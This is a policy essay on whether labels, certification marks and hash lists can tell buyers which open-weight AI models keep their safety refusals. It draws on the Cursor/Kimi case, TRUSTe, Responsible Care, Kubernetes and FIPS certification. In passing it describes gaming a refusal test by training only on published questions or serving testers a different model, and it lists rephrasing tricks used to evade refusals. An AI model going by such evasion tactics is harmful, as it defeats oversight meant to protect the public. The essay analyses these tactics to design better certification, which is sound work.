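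The developer's identity predicted how much a model's documentation said about safety much better than the model's popularity did. Meta and Google wrote a lot about safety, and Alibaba wrote comparatively little. Reputation could therefore still matter at the company level. A company with a valuable name may use the same careful template for all its models, including those that hardly anyone downloads. But Alibaba has a valuable name too, so a valuable name evidently doesn't guarantee thorough documentation.

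### Cursor names its base model

A better test would be what happens when outsiders catch a developer hiding something. One such case, in March 2026, involved Cursor, which makes coding software, although the issue was attribution rather than safety.

On 19 March Cursor launched a model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it had built it from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5" in the software's network traffic, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and its co-founder Aman Sanger admitted, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base", according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

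Cursor continued to name its base models. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and explains that the company chose it after testing possible base models for coding knowledge and other abilities. In May, the launch announcement for the next version, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, also named the base model.

Cursor had reasons to keep quiet about its base model. VentureBeat notes that investors valued it at nearly $30 billion as an AI research company, and that some customers worry about Chinese technology. Handy AI's *Model Drop* warns that a base model trained in Beijing rules out Composer 2.5 for some government and regulated work. Once people knew which base model Cursor used, it no longer gained from silence, and further denial would only have made it look worse.

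The exposure was partly due to luck. Cursor's previous model had blocked the kind of inspection that Fynn used, and Fynn thought the gap in Composer 2 was probably an oversight. Cursor soon closed it. If Cursor had blocked inspection from the start, it might have kept its secret for much longer.

Putting things right also required little of Cursor. It had to add a sentence, and it kept the model and the price. The next day, in a statement reproduced by Willison, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that a commercial partnership had authorised the use. VentureBeat raised the possibility that Cursor had at first failed to meet the licence's attribution requirement, but no penalty followed.

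A broken safety promise would be harder to expose and more expensive to fix than a failure to name the base model. No identifier in network traffic would reveal that a developer had skipped its safety tests. Getting a model to refuse harmful requests again could require more training, cause a delay and annoy some customers. Customers also can't tell from the base model's name whether its safeguards are still there. Cursor said that its own training accounted for about three-quarters of the computing behind Composer 2, which left ample opportunity for the model's behaviour to change.

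### A label that nobody owns

Programmers have upheld one shared commitment, open source, for more than 25 years with little more than reputation and a name. Supporters tried to register "open source" as an American trademark in the late 1990s, but the Open Source Initiative gave up in 1999, explaining that the trademark office was almost certain to reject the term as too descriptive. It therefore has no registered trademark for the term to enforce against a company that misuses it.

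Most software developers respect the definition anyway. GitHub's guide to choosing a licence offers only licences that allow any use, and warns that businesses "won't touch a project without this protection". The deepfake developers felt bound by the same norm. One leader complained that open source gave him no control over what people did with the software, though he had helped choose the licence. A moderator thought abandoning open source would "kill the project", partly because volunteers would stop helping.

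The conditions for reputation to work are unusually good here. A licence is public, and anyone who knows the definition can check it in minutes, so *p* is close to 1. When a company misuses the label, it harms its own users, who can complain or leave. A project that keeps the label gets free help and easier approval from corporate lawyers, so *V* is substantial. A promise to test a model for dangerous abilities has few of these advantages.

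The "open source" label constrains AI developers less. In 2023 the Open Source Initiative objected to Meta calling Llama 2 open source, because its licence excluded some uses and some very large companies. Meta kept using the term. In 2024 the initiative published a separate definition for AI, which requires detailed information about the training data but not always the data itself. Critics replied that nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its data. When experts disagree about what a label requires, a company can dismiss the accusation that it is misusing the label.

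Others also use "open source" loosely. VentureBeat called Kimi K2.5 open source in an article that also described its licence as a modified MIT licence. eWEEK and Cursor did too, despite the dispute over Moonshot's display clause.

Where the definition does hold, it can work against safety commitments. A developer loses the label if its licence bans fraud, but can release a model with no safeguards and keep the label, provided it meets the other requirements.

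## When does a certification mark tell buyers the truth?

The owner of a certification mark sets the standard that products must meet to carry it, and can take the mark away from a company that misuses it. Nobody can do that with the label "open source", because nobody owns it. *Certification mark applications*, a guide from the US Patent and Trademark Office, gives the example of an LG dishwasher. The LG logo shows buyers whose product it is, and the Energy Star logo shows that it meets the Environmental Protection Agency's standard for energy efficiency.

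A similar mark for safeguards would let a hospital choose a derivative of M without knowing anything about its maker. A student with a carefully made model and no track record could earn trust by passing a test. Whether the hospital should trust the mark depends on who applies for it and how well the mark's owner checks them.

### What the law asks of the owner

An American applicant must give the trademark office a copy of its standards before it can register the mark. The registration also contains a certification statement, which defines exactly what the mark certifies (Rubin, 2019). The applicant must declare that it controls how others use the mark and doesn't make or market the certified goods itself, although it may advertise the scheme.

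Anyone who expects the registration to harm them can ask the office to cancel it, and so can the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration* lists four grounds that apply only to certification marks. The owner can lose the registration if it:

- does not control the use of the mark, or cannot legitimately do so
- produces or markets goods or services that carry the mark
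- lets people use the mark for any purpose other than certifying
- discriminates by refusing to certify someone who meets the standard.

The laboratory therefore couldn't put its own certification mark on M. The law firm Finnegan explains that a mark's owner would compromise the standard's integrity if it both set the standard and sold goods under it. The laboratory could certify other people's models, or leave certification to a separate organisation.

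The owner of a certification mark also couldn't turn applicants away because it disliked them. If the standard required a model to refuse 95% of a set of dangerous requests, and the stranger retrained M2 until it passed, M2 would qualify. The owner of an ordinary trademark has much more freedom, which is how Mozilla could reach an agreement with Ubuntu and not with Debian over nearly identical browsers.

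The European Union is stricter than the United States about who may own a certification mark. According to *EU certification marks*, a guide from the EU's trade mark office (EUIPO), an applicant must declare that it doesn't supply goods or services "of the kind certified". An American laboratory may certify its rivals' models if it keeps the mark off its own, but in the EU a company that supplies models couldn't own a certification mark for models. The law firm Fross Zelnick notes that EU applicants must also file, within two months, detailed rules for using the mark.

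None of the American grounds for cancelling a certification mark concerns how demanding its standard is, so a mark could lawfully certify merely that a developer had read a safety guide. Fromer (2017), in *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)*, argues that the law leaves certifiers too much discretion. In a passage quoted in *What is a certification mark?* (2017), she complains that the trademark office accepts "a wisp of information in vague and general terms" as a standard. Her main concern is unfair exclusion, but a vague standard also makes it hard for buyers to know what requirements a product had to meet.

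### Who applies for a label

Suppose developers publish 1,000 derivatives of M, of which 100 are unsafe. A label for safe models becomes available, and developers submit 60 of the unsafe models (60%) but only 270 of the safe ones (30%). All the safe submissions pass, so the value of the label depends on how many of the unsafe ones the certifier catches.

| Unsafe applicants caught | Unsafe releases with the label | Safe releases with the label | Unsafe share of labelled releases | Unsafe share of unlabelled releases |
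|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 270 | 18.2% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 30 | 270 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 6 | 270 | 2.2% | 13.0% |

If the certifier checks nothing, a labelled model is three times as likely to be unsafe as an unlabelled one. This happens because the developers of the least safe models want the label most, which economists call adverse selection. Even if the certifier catches half of these models, buyers learn nothing about safety from the label.

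Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. A label should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy developers are more likely to end up with it than untrustworthy ones, counting those who never apply. In this example, that means

*s* > *u* × (1 − *d*)

where *s* is the share of safe developers who apply, *u* is the share of unsafe developers who apply, and *d* is the share of unsafe applicants that the certifier catches. With *s* at 30% and *u* at 60%, *d* has to be above 50%. If unsafe developers were three times as likely to apply as safe ones, the certifier would have to catch more than two-thirds of them. Mistakes in the other direction also matter. If the test wrongly failed one safe applicant in five, the certifier in the original example would need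 to catch more than 60% of the unsafe ones.

Unsafe developers may be keener to get the mark than safe ones because they have more to gain. A developer with a doubtful record can use it to win trust it hasn't earned, while a laboratory that buyers already trust can do without it. The certifier has to worry about developers who want business customers and know, or suspect, that their fine-tuning has weakened M's refusals. Makers of openly uncensored models are not a concern, since their audience doesn't want a safety label.

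Even a good label would leave buyers with a difficult choice. In the bottom row of the table, 630 of the 900 safe releases have no label because their developers never applied. A hospital that accepted only labelled models would rule out 70% of the safe ones.

### The TRUSTe seal

Edelman studied TRUSTe, which let websites display a privacy seal if they met its requirements. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal prominently. Direct Revenue also held the seal, although its advertising software was known for being installed on people's computers without their consent.

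Edelman took about half a million popular websites from an internet provider's list and looked up their ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each sign-up form a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites on the list, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings, compared with 2.5% of the other sites.

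Edelman's figures also show that the seal failed the condition for a useful label. About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. The pattern persisted when he allowed for the sites' popularity, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it and on complaints from users. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It said it had revoked only two certifications in ten years. Members paid up to $7,999 a year, so TRUSTe earned money from a site only if it certified it.

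A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, charged similar fees but checked applicants more thoroughly. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and follow about three dozen rules. Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine sites on the list were untrustworthy, about 1%, but with so few sites, the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or forms, those with the seal were estimated to be more likely to be untrustworthy than the others, but that difference wasn't significant either. Edelman's view that this seal had some value is plausible, but his data don't establish it.

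Thorough checking also kept BBBOnLine's privacy scheme small. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed to new applicants. The same organisation ran another scheme with less scrutiny and about 50,000 members, which Edelman found somewhat less trustworthy.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman published an early version. It replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Of the four bad sites Edelman had named, two had left the scheme and TRUSTe had listed a third by mistake. It also thought SiteAdvisor was sometimes too harsh, but conceded that TRUSTe "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

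Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites had held the seal for at least 13 months and the other for at least eight, and that both had bad practices throughout. A 12% failure rate also doesn't show how many bad applicants passed. Edelman had a connection of his own to disclose, since he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe had a better defence, which was that its seal covered only web privacy. Its rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what its software could do, so a site could follow them all and still get a bad rating from SiteAdvisor. Edelman thought this made little difference, because users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. People might misread an AI label in the same way. If a mark showed only that a model refused to help with weapons, a hurried buyer might well assume it refused to help with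 fraud too.

Edelman suggests that buyers who learn slowly can go on trusting a bad seal for a long time, because the first members' good behaviour keeps its reputation up. While buyers trust the seal, companies still have a reason to apply for it. TRUSTe had 28 certified sites in January 1998, and none of them was untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, and 3.4% of them were untrustworthy. This trend is approximate because Edelman had to judge past members by their recent ratings.

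The FTC endorsed website privacy seals in 1999 as an alternative to regulating online privacy in detail. In November 2014 it announced that TRUSTe, which issued such seals, had agreed to pay $200,000 to settle charges that it skipped promised annual checks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. The FTC relied on its power to stop companies from deceiving consumers, and did not need to show that any particular site was untrustworthy.

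### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry set up Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so all of them suffered. The industry's main trade association made the scheme compulsory for its members, so it resembled what the USPTO calls a collective mark, which shows that a company belongs to an organisation whose standards it must meet.

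The scheme's six codes contained over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could meet that requirement by using less paper in their offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

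King and Lenox (2000) studied the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, as were larger and better-known companies. Heavy polluters have more need of the protection membership offers, and well-known companies have more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

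Members also improved more slowly than non-members in some analyses. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants, so they were cautious about claiming that membership made things worse, but more confident that it hadn't helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully advertise falling pollution even if the scheme had caused none of it.

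In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried harder to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join without directly changing what its Louisiana plant emits. They covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and measured pollution intensity (toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee).

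Their main estimates showed no significant effect, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In several other specifications, members' pollution intensity was 7% to 9% higher than that of comparable non-members, which is more than the average plant's yearly improvement of 6%. In their later analysis of a larger sample, the increase was about 15%.

The industry responded by changing the scheme. Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of it, told Duke University's student newspaper that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). From 2005, every member had to have outside auditors certify its management system.

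Those audits don't seem to have reduced pollution. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

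The most likely explanation is that the auditors were checking procedures rather than emissions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that auditors check whether a company has procedures for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, but the standard doesn't specify how much a plant may emit. Legal requirements had also grown, from covering 13% of the scheme's original activities in 1988 to 75% by 2002, so much of what members promised was no longer voluntary. Similarly, TRUSTe's first rule required a way to unsubscribe from emails, which federal law already required.

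Responsible Care did better on accidents in its early years. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. An explosion damages the company's own plant and quickly makes the news, so members had good reasons to follow the scheme's safety advice. They had less reason to spend money on reducing emissions that mostly harmed other people.

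If AI developers behaved similarly, a scheme without penalties might help the hospital that wants to keep M's refusals but weakens them by accident. It would do much less about a developer who profits from weak refusals.

Members may have gained from the scheme whether or not their pollution fell. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry began regulating itself. Fewer or milder accidents might be part of the reason, but a trade association can also protect its members by improving their image.

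The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. The 2024 edition reported a 2% rise since 2017, along with a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting these pollutants. Neither edition compares members with non-members, so readers can't tell how much of any change is due to Responsible Care.

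### Schemes that had force behind them

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to inspect their own plants. They cite Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. The institute could also turn to the government. It twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

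King and Lenox infer that an industry scheme needs "informed outsiders" to administer penalties, meaning people who can see how members perform and have no stake in excusing them. They mention government agencies, independent certifiers and the press. The stranger who made M2 would have little to fear from most of these outsiders, but a company selling a derivative to hospitals would have a lot to lose.

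Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark appears on many American electrical products, is a closer parallel to a label for models. It began in Chicago in 1894 with backing from insurers worried about fires from the new electrical equipment. It tests samples of a product against a detailed written standard, and its inspectors then make unannounced factory visits to check that the manufacturer is still making the product it submitted.

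Manufacturers pay for this certification, just as websites paid TRUSTe. The payment seems to do less damage because other people also depend on the result. An insurer loses money when a certified heater burns a house down, and investigators can often trace the fire to the heater. Many electrical codes and workplace rules also require equipment that a recognised laboratory has tested. A manufacturer with a dangerous product can't simply do without the mark, and a laboratory that passed too many dangerous products could lose its recognition.

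The mark meets the conditions that TRUSTe and Responsible Care failed to meet. Testers examine the product itself and come back later, and insurers have a financial reason to notice mistakes. The mark's long life doesn't prove that it works, since TRUSTe's seal also lasted for years. Much of its influence comes from codes and regulations, so it doesn't show that a name can succeed alone.

### Labels for AI

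Some AI companies already advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 for how organisations manage AI. Anthropic, for instance, announced its certificate in January 2025. Outside auditors check that the company has suitable policies, assigns responsibility for risks and reviews its own performance.

The later version of Responsible Care takes the same approach. The industry modelled the programme's audits on ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 survey of research on ISO 14001 gives some grounds for optimism. Two of the more systematic studies found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones, although another found that certification did not predict emissions reductions.

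A management certificate may therefore be worth something, but it doesn't cover what the hospital wants to know. An auditor can confirm that the laboratory has a procedure for testing models without finding out how often M refuses a dangerous request. The certificate also belongs to the laboratory, so someone who fine-tunes M has no right to claim it, because they get the weights but not the laboratory's staff or procedures.

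AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for their users), is closer to the UL model. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025 and combines it with outside audits and insurance. Certification includes technical tests of the agent and a review of the applicant's procedures. Unlike TRUSTe, an insurer that has to pay when a certified agent causes a loss has a reason to want accurate tests.

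That incentive weakens if the policy excludes the most serious losses or if victims can't show that the agent caused their losses, because the insurer then loses little by being lenient. Comparing losses at certified and uncertified companies would give the best evidence of whether the certificate means anything. The scheme is also designed for companies that need to reassure customers, and the stranger has no customers and no reason to buy insurance.

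A label for open-weight models would have to handle far more products than BBBOnLine, which struggled to check a few hundred websites properly. Hugging Face has more than two million models. A certifier could save work by automatically testing every applicant's model with the same set of dangerous requests. This would measure the model's behaviour directly, whereas neither TRUSTe nor Responsible Care directly measured what people cared about.

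The certifier would then have to decide whether to publish the questions. If it did, a developer could train a model to refuse those questions and little else, and *d* would fall just when buyers had begun to rely on the label. If it kept them secret, a developer whose model failed could not easily tell whether the certifier had applied the standard fairly, as American law requires. The certifier could publish the types of request and the pass mark, change the questions regularly, and have an independent reviewer examine disputed results. Someone would have to pay for each of these measures, and for testing free models whose makers earn nothing from them.

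## Can a tested name be tied to code or weights that anyone can change?

A test result describes only the copy that was tested. If M passes a certifier's safety test on Monday, anyone can download it on Tuesday, change it and still call it certified. The owner of a tested name therefore has to decide which later copies the result covers.

Two long-running schemes for open source software treat altered versions differently. Companies may sell altered versions of Kubernetes under its name if their products still pass the project's tests. The US standard for encryption software ties each certificate to an exact version, so a user who edits that version can no longer rely on the certificate.

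### How a product earns the name Kubernetes

Kubernetes is open source software for running programs across many computers. When its certification scheme was announced in 2017, companies and volunteers already offered more than 60 versions, and customers wanted programs written for one to work on the others. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) runs the scheme and is part of the Linux Foundation, which owns the trademark.

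Suppose a company called XYZ changes the code and wants to sell the result as "XYZ Kubernetes". It needs no permission to change the code, but it does for the name. CNCF's instructions and CNCF's terms set out the process:

1. XYZ runs the conformance tests, a public set that comes from the project's own test suite. A run can take an hour or more, and XYZ may not skip any test.
2. XYZ posts four files on GitHub: two test logs, a description of the product, and instructions for reproducing the results.
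3. Software checks the files for missing or failed tests, and then a reviewer looks at them.
4. XYZ signs the terms and pays a fee, unless it is a CNCF member or a non-profit.
5. XYZ may then display the "Certified Kubernetes" mark and sell the product as "XYZ Kubernetes".

The permission covers one release of Kubernetes and expires 12 months after that release or nine months after the next one, whichever is later. XYZ can keep using the name only if it passes the tests for newer releases, so in practice it must recertify about once a year.

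XYZ tests its own product, which somewhat resembles TRUSTe's reliance on what websites said about themselves, but CNCF publishes the results, and XYZ isn't allowed to stop its customers from running the same tests. If a customer finds a failure and the Linux Foundation notifies XYZ, the company has 30 days to submit a passing result. If it doesn't, it must remove the name from its website and marketing within another 30 days.

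The same 30-day rule applies if XYZ updates its product and the new version no longer conforms. CNCF doesn't test every update, so XYZ could rewrite half the program between certifications and would lose the name only if somebody noticed that the product no longer conformed. The scheme therefore ties the name to how the product behaves and relies on customers to notice when that changes.

These terms would also do much better in court than the Freecycle Network's email, because they set a written standard and let the Linux Foundation inspect products and end the permission. They don't amount to an endorsement, and XYZ may not describe its product as "certified by CNCF".

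By November 2025 the scheme covered more than 100 products, according to CNCF (2025), although CNCF's web page *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance* gives the number as over 90. Both figures show that many competing companies will accept a shared test in return for a name that customers recognise, but not how many of these products would have been compatible without the scheme.

CNCF launched a second scheme that month, for platforms that run AI software. The board resolution that approved it lets members use the new marks if their products meet the technical requirements and they accept the branding rules and standard terms (CNCF, 2025). The number of certified platforms grew from 18 to 31 by March 2026. Companies were still assessing themselves at that point, but CNCF planned to introduce automated tests (CNCF, 2026).

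The AI scheme sets requirements for matters such as fast communication between the parts of a large job, but not for whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A certified platform could therefore run M2 as well as it runs M.

### A certificate for one exact version

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and create keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner have run a programme to validate modules against the standard since 1995. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and government reviewers check the laboratory's report. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need encryption, so makers have a strong reason to apply.

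Each certificate names a version of the module, its maker, and the environment in which the laboratory tested it. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) explains what happens after a change:

| Change | Effect on the validation |
|---|---|
| A user edits the module | The validation no longer applies to that user's copy |
| A user recompiles the unchanged source code | The validation still applies if the module's published policy allows this and the user follows its instructions exactly |
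| The maker changes something unrelated to security | A laboratory confirms this and tests whatever the change affects |
| The maker changes less than 30% of the security features in every category | A laboratory tests the affected features and runs a standard set of further tests |
| The maker changes more than that | The module goes through full validation again |
| The maker fixes a published security flaw | A laboratory confirms that the security changes only correct the flaw |
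| Another company sells the identical module under its own name | A laboratory confirms that the modules match, and the original maker agrees in writing |

In the last case, the validation still applies under the new name because the code is the same. Under the Kubernetes scheme, a company can keep using the name after it changes the code.

OpenSSL, a free encryption library, shows how this works for code that anyone may edit. It includes a separate module for people who need FIPS validation. OpenSSL began validating version 3.1.2 of the module in 2022 and received the certificate in March 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025). It tells users who need a validated module to build it only from source code that NIST has validated, though they may use a newer OpenSSL release for everything else. A company that patches the module can take its version to a laboratory and apply for a separate certificate, but it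 must give that version a distinct name and number.

OpenSSL's users therefore know exactly what NIST validated, but they may have to wait for fixes. By September 2026, OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* listed nearly 70 security flaws found since the release of version 3.1.2. Six were inside the FIPS module, including one that affected only version 3.6. Another could leak information through how long the module takes to create a certain kind of digital signature. OpenSSL advised users not to make such signatures with the module where an attacker might be running programs in the same data centre.

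OpenSSL also produces corrected versions and can ask NIST to add them to the certificate. Until NIST adds a corrected version, a user who installs it no longer has a validated module. In September 2026 the certificate still covered only version 3.1.2. OpenSSL (2025) had submitted version 3.5.4 in October 2025, and it was still under review.

An exact certificate for M would create the same problem. If the laboratory trained M to resist a new way around its refusals, the improved version would at first have no certificate. A cautious buyer who insisted on certified models would then have to use the weaker version, which would still be certified.

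### Checking that a file is unchanged

An exact certificate is useful only if buyers can tell whether they have the certified version. They can check with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. If someone changes a single number in M's weights, the hash changes completely, and in practice nobody can make another file with the same hash. The hospital can calculate the hash of its download and compare it with the one the laboratory published. OpenSSL's installer uses a similar check, recording a checksum of the FIPS module on each computer.

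Anyone who replaced M on a download page could replace the published hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. The laboratory signs the hash with a secret key, and the hospital checks the signature with a matching public key that it got from the laboratory earlier. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file, but not that the model is safe. The stranger can also sign M2 with a different secret key, and that signature will be valid when checked with the public key that matches it.

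Hashes and signatures don't show whether a change is harmless or dangerous. If a volunteer compresses M to run on a laptop, its hash will no longer match, and neither will the hash of M2. The hospital learns only that its file differs from the laboratory's.

A hash also covers only the files included in its calculation. Models usually come with small text files that specify how other software should format a conversation for the model. An engineer discovered how much these files matter when testing Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the test, which involved tool calls, where a model uses another program to do something such as run a search.

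Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls in response to 4,000 requests, while the same model running on vLLM made only 218. vLLM was leaving out a setting that marked the model's turn to reply, so the model often continued the user's text instead. vLLM also inserted stray characters where an earlier message had been empty, and rejected some tool calls because their labels were in a slightly different format.

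Moonshot fixed the first two faults by updating the small text files. On a repeat test, the model made 1,007 valid tool calls according to the article's table, or 971 according to its text. These fixes would not have changed a hash of the weights alone.

The repeat test still produced over 300 faulty tool calls. Sometimes the model tried to use tools that the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's service has an extra component that prevents this, which vLLM lacked. Customers of two companies could therefore use identical weights and get noticeably different behaviour. The test didn't measure refusals, but a badly formatted conversation could plausibly affect those too, so a safety certificate should cover the text files as well as the weights.

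### Testing a copy on someone else's computer

A hospital that uses M through a hosting company never receives the files, so it can't hash them. The company could send the hospital the correct hash for M while running M2. The hospital can only test the service by asking it questions and judging the answers.

Moonshot AI built the Kimi Vendor Verifier to test services in this way. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported strange test scores for K2 Thinking, one of Moonshot's models. Many resulted from wrong settings, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between its service and other companies'. It worried that users who couldn't tell a weak model from a badly run one would lose trust in open models altogether.

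The verifier has six checks:

| Check | What it is meant to find |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Services that don't enforce Moonshot's settings, including those for how randomly the model chooses words |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing different kinds of images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Memory faults and damage from compression that show up only in long answers |
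| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format |
| SWE-Bench | Failures on complete programming tasks |

A service must pass the first check before it can take the others. Moonshot's own service scored 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on MMMU Pro and 98.4 on AIME 2025, and other companies can use these scores as a target. The announcement includes no scores for those companies, but Moonshot promised a public leaderboard. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight specialised chips each. A hosting company can afford this, but it would be expensive for a student who wants to check a free model.

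Users can run most of the checks themselves, as Kubernetes customers can, although Moonshot hasn't released its SWE-Bench check. Running the checks independently matters because Moonshot sells access to Kimi and so competes with the companies it grades.

All six checks concern accuracy, and none includes a dangerous request. Since a model with its refusals removed is about as useful as before, a company could probably run an uncensored copy of Kimi and pass every check. The method would also work for safety if Moonshot sent the same few hundred dangerous requests to its own service and each of the others, then compared how often they refuse.

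A dishonest company might try to recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model while giving customers the altered one. The tester could make this harder by opening ordinary accounts, varying the questions and returning at unpredictable times. Even an honest company may change its software a week after passing, so a result for a service goes out of date faster than a result for a file.

### Why a label shouldn't travel as text

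The laboratory could put a safety label in a text file next to M's weights and ask people to pass it on. Many permissive licences already call for this with licence texts and copyright notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rarely pass these on with models.

Researchers traced 124,278 supply chains, each leading from a training dataset to a model and then to an application on GitHub. Among 4,077 models labelled with one of three popular permissive licences, 95.8% didn't include the licence's full text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Large organisations did no better than others. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers, only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

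The two sites' designs probably explain much of this gap. On GitHub, people normally add the licence as a separate file. On Hugging Face, they usually name it in the model's description, and many apparently assume this is enough. A laboratory doesn't breach its own licence by leaving out the text, but anyone who redistributes the model then has no licence text to pass on.

Jewitt and colleagues also found that applications rarely kept a model's copyright notice, even when the original publisher had fully documented the model. Of the 2,104 cases in which an application used one of these few models, the application had kept the notice in only 121 (5.75%).

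The true rate of compliance may be somewhat higher. The researchers counted a notice only if its wording matched the original, so a programmer who credited the model in other words would have been counted as non-compliant. Some applications may not have needed the notice, because they only download the model when they run. The sample also left out most models, because the researchers needed to know a model's training data to trace a chain, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have their training data listed.

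Even if the true figure were several times higher, most people who use M through an application would never see a label that depended on programmers copying a file. Copying the label could also do more harm than losing it, because the stranger might copy all of M's text files into M2 without thinking, and M2 would then carry a safety label that M had earned. If the laboratory had put the label in the NOTICE file, a conscientious person might even think that the Apache licence required them to copy it.

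It would be safer for the certifier to publish a list of the hashes of models that have passed. Anyone with a copy of a model could calculate its hash and look it up. They would find M even if all its text files were missing, but they would not find M2, whatever labels the stranger had copied. The certifier could also withdraw a certificate by changing one entry, without having to find every copy. NIST and CNCF publish lists of what they have certified, though people look up products there by name and version.

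The list wouldn't help a buyer find out what had happened to a model that wasn't on it. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face. The licence was missing for more than half of the models, as was the method used to make one model from another. They trained software to fill these gaps using each model's tags and configuration file, which describes its structure.

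With the gaps filled, Ajibode and colleagues could trace 131,788 family lines by method, up from 31,795, and fine-tuning was the most common method. These results rely on predictions, some of which will be wrong, but they suggest that the descriptions often omit the kind of change most likely to weaken a model's refusals. The software might identify M2 as a fine-tuned model, but a buyer couldn't use it to learn whether M2 still refuses dangerous requests.

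### Why compatibility is easier to certify than safety

A customer whose program won't run on XYZ Kubernetes notices quickly, complains, and can run the public tests to prove that the product is at fault. XYZ would probably want to fix the fault even if CNCF had no rules, because incompatible products lose sales.

Most of M's users would never notice if its refusals were removed. The hospital, for example, uses M to summarise patients' notes, and M2 may do this equally well. Fraudsters may notice but won't complain, and their victims rarely know which model was involved. Unlike CNCF, a safety certifier therefore can't rely on users to report failures and has to keep looking for them itself.

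The tests are also easier to write for Kubernetes than for M. The project decides which features every product must support and can test each of them. Passing doesn't rule out every fault, but it is close to what "conformant" means. A customer's program also isn't written to look for a feature the testers forgot, whereas people who want M's help with fraud will rephrase their requests, split them into innocent-looking parts or try another language until something works.

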